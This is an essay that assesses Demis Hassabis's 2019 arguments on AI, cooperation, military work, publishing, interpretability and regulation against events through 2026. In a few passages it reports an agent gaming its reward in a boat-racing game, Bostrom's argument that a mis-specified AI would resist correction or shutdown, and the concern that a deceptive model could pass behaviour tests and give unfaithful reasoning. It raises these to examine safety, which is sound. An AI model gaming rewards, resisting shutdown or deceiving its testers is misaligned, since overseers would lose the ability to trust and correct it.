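The first premise has held up reasonably well, at least for resources. The IEA says more than 3 billion people live in areas of high water stress, almost 1 billion more than two decades ago.

The second premise is doubtful, because behaviour can change a lot without people becoming much less selfish. During Australia's drought in the early 2000s, Southeast Queensland focused on getting people to use less water, and use per person fell by 40% over a decade. The Perth region built desalination plants, which eased the shortage, but water use fell by only about 10% and each litre took twice as much energy to supply. However, Queensland had a single government and an obvious emergency. The world has neither on climate, so Hassabis's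 third premise is stronger for global problems than for local ones.

Solar power is the best evidence for relying on technology, but it counts against the fourth premise because it succeeded before AI had much to do with it. Governments also paid for much of it through subsidies, the kind of political behaviour Hassabis had more or less given up on.

Another problem is that only the fourth premise supports the optimism. The first three are reasons to invest in AI. If people won't cooperate and only new technology can save them, they badly need AI to work, but that doesn't make it more likely to work.

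Inequality fits the argument worst, because it concerns who gets what, and an invention can make everyone richer while widening the gap. Ambulkar and colleagues describe something like this in desalination, where investors in some places supply profitable areas with good water and leave the others without, though they call the evidence so far inconclusive. The usual reply is that sharing is easier when there is more to go round. AlphaFold is a good example, since Google could give its predictions to the whole world at little extra cost, but each extra dose of a drug or length of water pipe costs money. Hassabis hopes that Isomorphic will earn enough from treating the diseases of rich countries to develop cures for those of poor countries without needing a return, but that would depend on its owners' generosity.

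At Stanford, Hassabis said the benefits had to reach everyone, asked "how's that going to be done?", and wanted economists to start working on it now. He didn't claim that abundance would settle the matter. His position is sensible, but in taking it he concedes that technology alone won't solve one of the three problems he had given Fry.

The other difficulty is the fourth premise's condition that AI be deployed for everyone's benefit. That takes cooperation between companies and between governments, and Hassabis turned to AI in the first place because of a lack of cooperation. By 2026 he was describing the AI race itself as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by being selfish whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Climate change has the same structure, and in the AI race a laboratory that takes extra time over safety loses ground to one that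 doesn't.

Hassabis partly anticipates this. Straight after telling Fry that society should double down on technology, he adds that "we should try both". This position is more reasonable, but it weakens his argument because it depends partly on people behaving better, which he saw little sign of.

A better reply is that good technology reduces the need for cooperation. When clean power cost far more than coal, cutting emissions required a sacrifice, so each country had reason to let others go first. Now that solar is often the cheapest option, even a selfish government will build it. This works well for climate change, and it's the best argument for Hassabis's bet. It doesn't help with AI itself, because careful development is still slower and more expensive than careless development. There are far fewer leading AI laboratories than countries, which should make an agreement easier to reach,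 but the laboratories are part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

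## The dangers Hassabis named and the safeguards he proposed

Hassabis's optimism depends on people building AI in the right way, and he discusses two ways it could go wrong. An AI system might not do what its makers want, or bad actors might use the methods its makers publish to do harm.

Hassabis briefly discusses the first danger, asking how to make sure that AGI systems "do exactly what we want", how to program in values and how to specify goals. He says that people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom worry about these questions and Legg leads a team working on them. Hassabis expects a lot more of this work "over the next decade or two".

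Goals are hard to specify correctly. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Bostrom worries about a much more capable system whose goal is slightly wrong. Such a system would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, because either would keep it from reaching its goal.

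Hassabis explains none of this to Fry, and he never describes a catastrophe. He does take the possibility seriously, since in May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he is still vague about it. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for safeguards to "maintain control" of AI systems that improve themselves, but didn't say what would happen if people lost control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis won't name the risks. Hassabis wrote only that "even the experts disagree". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the experts disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%.

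In 2019, Hassabis gave a timetable of a decade or two for working out how to specify an AGI's goals, which means between 2029 and 2039. He now expects AGI by the end of 2029, so on his own estimates, researchers could still be working on the problem after somebody has built an AGI.

Hassabis says much more about bad actors. He thinks laboratories can reduce the danger by refusing harmful work, being careful about what they publish, learning how neural networks work, and agreeing on rules with the rest of society.

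### Military work and surveillance

Hassabis tells Fry that DeepMind has committed to staying out of certain applications, such as "military and surveillance". The commitment went back to 2014. According to Mowshowitz, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like Google's later contract with the Pentagon would happen. In 2018 Hassabis and DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. That year Google promised not to pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", after a backlash over a defence contract called Project Maven.

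Hassabis's statement to Fry was broader than either text, but it covered only DeepMind's own work. That limit made sense while DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory. After the 2023 merger, DeepMind made Gemini, the family of models that Google sells, so it could no longer stay out of military work unless Google did too.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that the deleted passage was titled "AI applications we will not pursue". Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight" and mentions international law and human rights. Google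 thus replaced a list of what it would not do with a description of how it would decide. Hassabis co-wrote Google's announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. A letter from US Senator Markey's office criticised the announcement's language as vague.

The Pentagon contract followed in April 2026. It lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for over two years, resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes trying for months to stop the deal from the inside. He finally messaged Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, but Google signed without adopting his proposal.

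Hassabis says that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this can't be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban. Turner is right about the published principles. Hassabis may mean that he still weighs benefits against harms, but he told Fry's listeners that DeepMind would refuse particular uses, and Google no longer refuses them. It is harder to say whether he has broken the 2018 pledge. The contract permits a great deal, but that doesn't prove that anyone has put Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

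DeepMind's staff have since tried to win back a right of refusal for themselves. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the company's military contracts. On 12 November, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to allow a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December a vote was near, and Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

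### Publishing the research

Refusing to do harmful work doesn't stop others from doing it with DeepMind's methods. Hassabis says DeepMind has "always published everything we've done". He believes in peer review, and he thinks the field moves faster when researchers share ideas. He isn't worried about rivals, because by the time a paper comes out DeepMind should be one or two ideas further on.

"Everything" referred more to papers than to programs. DeepMind never released the trained networks behind AlphaGo, but volunteers used a paper on one of AlphaGo's successors to build their own version, Leela Zero. Open science should work this way, but the example also shows how much a stranger can do with a good paper. Staying ahead does not protect against bad actors, because they can do harm with an older method. Hassabis recognizes this, and later in the interview he wonders whether "this free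 exchange" of knowledge is still acceptable when the applications could be dangerous.

Hassabis was too confident about rivals. Google researchers published the transformer, OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, and by late 2022 Google had declared a "code red" to catch up. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish, and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The main reason for the increased secrecy was competition, which Hassabis had dismissed in 2019, rather than the reason that had troubled him then.

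Google still gives away some trained models, including its open Gemma models, which Pichai and Hassabis say have been downloaded more than 900 million times. Yet in July 2026 Hassabis warned, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond any government's control. He proposes testing the most capable models, open or closed, before release and exempting the rest. But he also wants to keep updating the threshold as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model as capable as today's best could fall below it in a year or two, and its makers could then release it untested, although it would be just as dangerous.

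### Virtual brain analytics and proofs

Hassabis also wanted to know what happens inside neural networks. DeepMind's "virtual brain analytics" project was inspired by fMRI, a brain scan that shows which regions are active during a task. He hoped for "a much better understanding of these systems" within a few years, and perhaps some mathematical proofs.

Artificial networks are in one way much easier to study than brains, because researchers can record every unit, change any of them and run the same example again. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing which units are active doesn't reveal what the network is doing. Interpretability researchers therefore look for combinations of units that stand for a single idea, and trace how these combinations affect one another.

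This has worked in some cases. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that when their model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it picked the rhyme before writing the second line. Changing that choice inside the network made it write a different line. But the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That year DeepMind's own interpretability team reported that a popular technique was worse than a much simpler one at spotting harmful requests, and cut back its work on the popular technique. As of 2026, interpretability can explain parts of what a model does and sometimes catch a problem, but it can't show that a model has no hidden aims. Hassabis wrote in July that progress in AI is "outpacing our understanding of the technology".

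In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved that small networks of 300 units, designed to keep aircraft from colliding, would give the right advice in certain situations. Nothing similar seems to exist for the behaviour of a model like Gemini, which is vastly larger. Another obstacle is the first danger, the difficulty of specifying what people want. AI systems can now prove very hard theorems, but somebody has to state the theorem first, and nobody knows how to write "this model will never help a terrorist" as a mathematical condition. It's more realistic to prove things about the ordinary software around a model, for instance that it can't send data to the internet.

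In his 2026 essay, Hassabis proposes testing how models behave, including whether they deceive people, and having them write out their reasoning in readable words. He doesn't mention proofs or scanning networks. His proposals offer less than he hoped for in 2019, because a deceptive model might behave well during the tests, and the reasoning it writes down might not be what produced its answer.

### Rules on the model of biology

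Hassabis points out that other scientists have dealt with dangerous knowledge before. He tells Fry that biologists have decades of experience working out "the rules of the road" with regulators and wider society, and he mentions synthetic biology, viruses, embryology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Hassabis wanted scientists to accept limits on AI before anything terrible happened, and there is some precedent for this in biology. In 1975, after a voluntary pause in some experiments, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for combining DNA from different species. The US government's medical research agency turned these precautions into conditions for its grants. In Britain, an inquiry into embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit of 14 days on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made this law in 1990.

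CRISPR is a more awkward example. In November 2018, less than a year before the episode, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Most of his colleagues were appalled, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The rules helped to make such experiments rare, but they did not prevent this one.

Rules are harder to enforce in AI than in biology. Most of the biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference depended on public grants, so their funders could make them comply, whereas the leading AI laboratories have private money and are racing one another. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is easy to check, but a general-purpose model has no single dangerous use to forbid. Growing a dangerous virus takes skill and equipment, while anyone can copy a model once its weights are public.

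By July 2026 Hassabis was using finance rather than biology as his model. He proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Laboratories would at first volunteer their best models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Mowshowitz thought the proposal much better than nothing, but agreed with Peter Wildeford that the industry might capture such a body and that it would need a real government regulator above it. Eli Tyre asked whether a laboratory could avoid oversight by keeping a powerful model to itself and using it to build better ones, which the plan Hassabis described would apparently allow.

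The government then dropped out of the plan. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that they had originally wanted federal oversight. A body like this could still develop good tests, but its members would fund it, and it would have trouble making them comply.

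### The argument for a technical lead

Fry asks whether other companies are following DeepMind on ethics. Hassabis says DeepMind can set an example because it is probably the biggest group in the field and an acknowledged leader. It helped create the Partnership on AI, in which companies discuss these issues, and it funds academics who study them independently. He hopes this will influence everybody else, but says DeepMind has to stay ahead because nobody would listen to its views on ethics "if you're not one of the leaders technologically".

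He isn't consistent about how far ahead a group has to be. He first says DeepMind needs "a technical lead", then a moment later that it's enough to be "close to the forefront". The second claim is much easier to defend, because several laboratories can be close at once and none of them has to win. His experience in 2026 supports that claim. He briefed the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory heads on his standards body, and told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive". Google wasn't leading at the time. In August its strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, according to Nolan.

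Some people are listened to about AI without building it. Bostrom never ran an AI laboratory, yet Hassabis cites him as someone whose worries DeepMind works on. Similarly, Warnock chaired Britain's inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology without being an embryologist. Hassabis's claim is more plausible for private negotiations between companies, which may exclude outsiders.

It's also doubtful that a leader's example changes what rivals do. Anthropic, one of the strongest laboratories in 2026, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. Although Anthropic's ethical objections were widely known, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified use.

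A bigger problem is that every laboratory can use the same argument. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build what they considered a safer company, and they too argued that they had to work on the most advanced models to have any influence. Each laboratory may be sincere, but they can't all be in front, so each has to speed up when another does, and all of them have less time for the safety work that was supposed to justify the lead.

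Hassabis could answer that if careful people slow down, careless people will get there first. This is a serious point for a single laboratory deciding alone. But a company six months ahead could stop for six months, test its systems thoroughly and still be level with its rivals. That would be the best reason to want a lead. Hassabis's argument, however, implies that the company would lose its influence by stopping. It could never risk using its lead for safety, so the lead wouldn't make anyone safer.

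He has since become much more worried about the race. In June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of a possible "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called this "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. In his July essay, he says the field needs time and space to get the next step right and isn't giving itself either. He doesn't consider whether reasoning like his in 2019 helped cause this.

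### Project Mario

DeepMind had already tested, with its own parent company, whether a technical lead brings influence. Google reportedly promised an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then more or less disappeared. DeepMind spent the next four years negotiating for stronger oversight of its technology by an independent board, so that Google alone would not control AGI. Sebastian Mallaby describes these talks, known as Project Mario, in his book *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

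The talks took place in the years of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, when DeepMind's reputation was at its height. If a technical lead gets people to listen, Google should have listened then. But the talks failed, and Hassabis was learning how little DeepMind's lead had achieved inside Google at about the time he was recommending a technical lead to Fry's listeners. The public learned of the failure only in 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks.

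DeepMind's lead may even have made Google less willing to give up control, because the better the research became, the more Google stood to lose. DeepMind also had little to bargain with, since Google was covering its losses.

Hassabis decided to redirect effort from the negotiations to building trust with Google's leaders, and he now says that "safety isn't about governance structures". He thinks he can do more good by taking part in decisions than through a board with legal powers.

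There is some evidence that formal powers achieve little if everyone with money or expertise opposes their use. Google's ethics board formally existed but did nothing. OpenAI had a much stronger structure, in which a non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff and investors revolted and he was back within days.

OpenAI's board at least forced a public fight, whereas trust in Hassabis operates in private, where outsiders can't tell whether it is working. Kirsch calls the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's approach. Hassabis hasn't said publicly whether he supported the contract. If he opposed it, Google overruled him, and his influence within the company didn't protect much. If he supported it, trust in him protected only what he still believed in, and that had changed since 2019.

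His move to chair in August 2026 makes the approach look weaker still, because it relied on trust in Hassabis and he no longer runs the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai and doesn't have the title of chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the laboratory, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis can still advise Pichai as Alphabet's chief scientist, perhaps on larger questions than before, and may well persuade him. But an adviser can't stop a contract, and a board with legal powers would have kept those powers when Hassabis changed jobs.

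### What the public would decide

Hassabis tells Fry that society has to decide how people use AI and how to share the benefits fairly. He doesn't want laboratories to settle these questions alone. He says the technology may take a PhD to understand, but some of the fundamentals are easy, and the public mostly needs to understand the consequences. This is a good argument for giving non-experts a say.

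Hassabis offers education, such as the podcast and the Royal Society events, and says there should be a lot more of it. This would teach listeners more about AI without giving them any more power over what DeepMind does with it. He doesn't suggest a vote, a citizens' panel or a public seat on any board, and he doesn't say what DeepMind would do if the public disagreed with it.

In his 2026 essay he again says that questions about values and the economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". Most members of the board he described to Axios would be independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Ordinary people would have a say only through the government's representatives, and the plan the three companies were pursuing in September had no government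 oversight.
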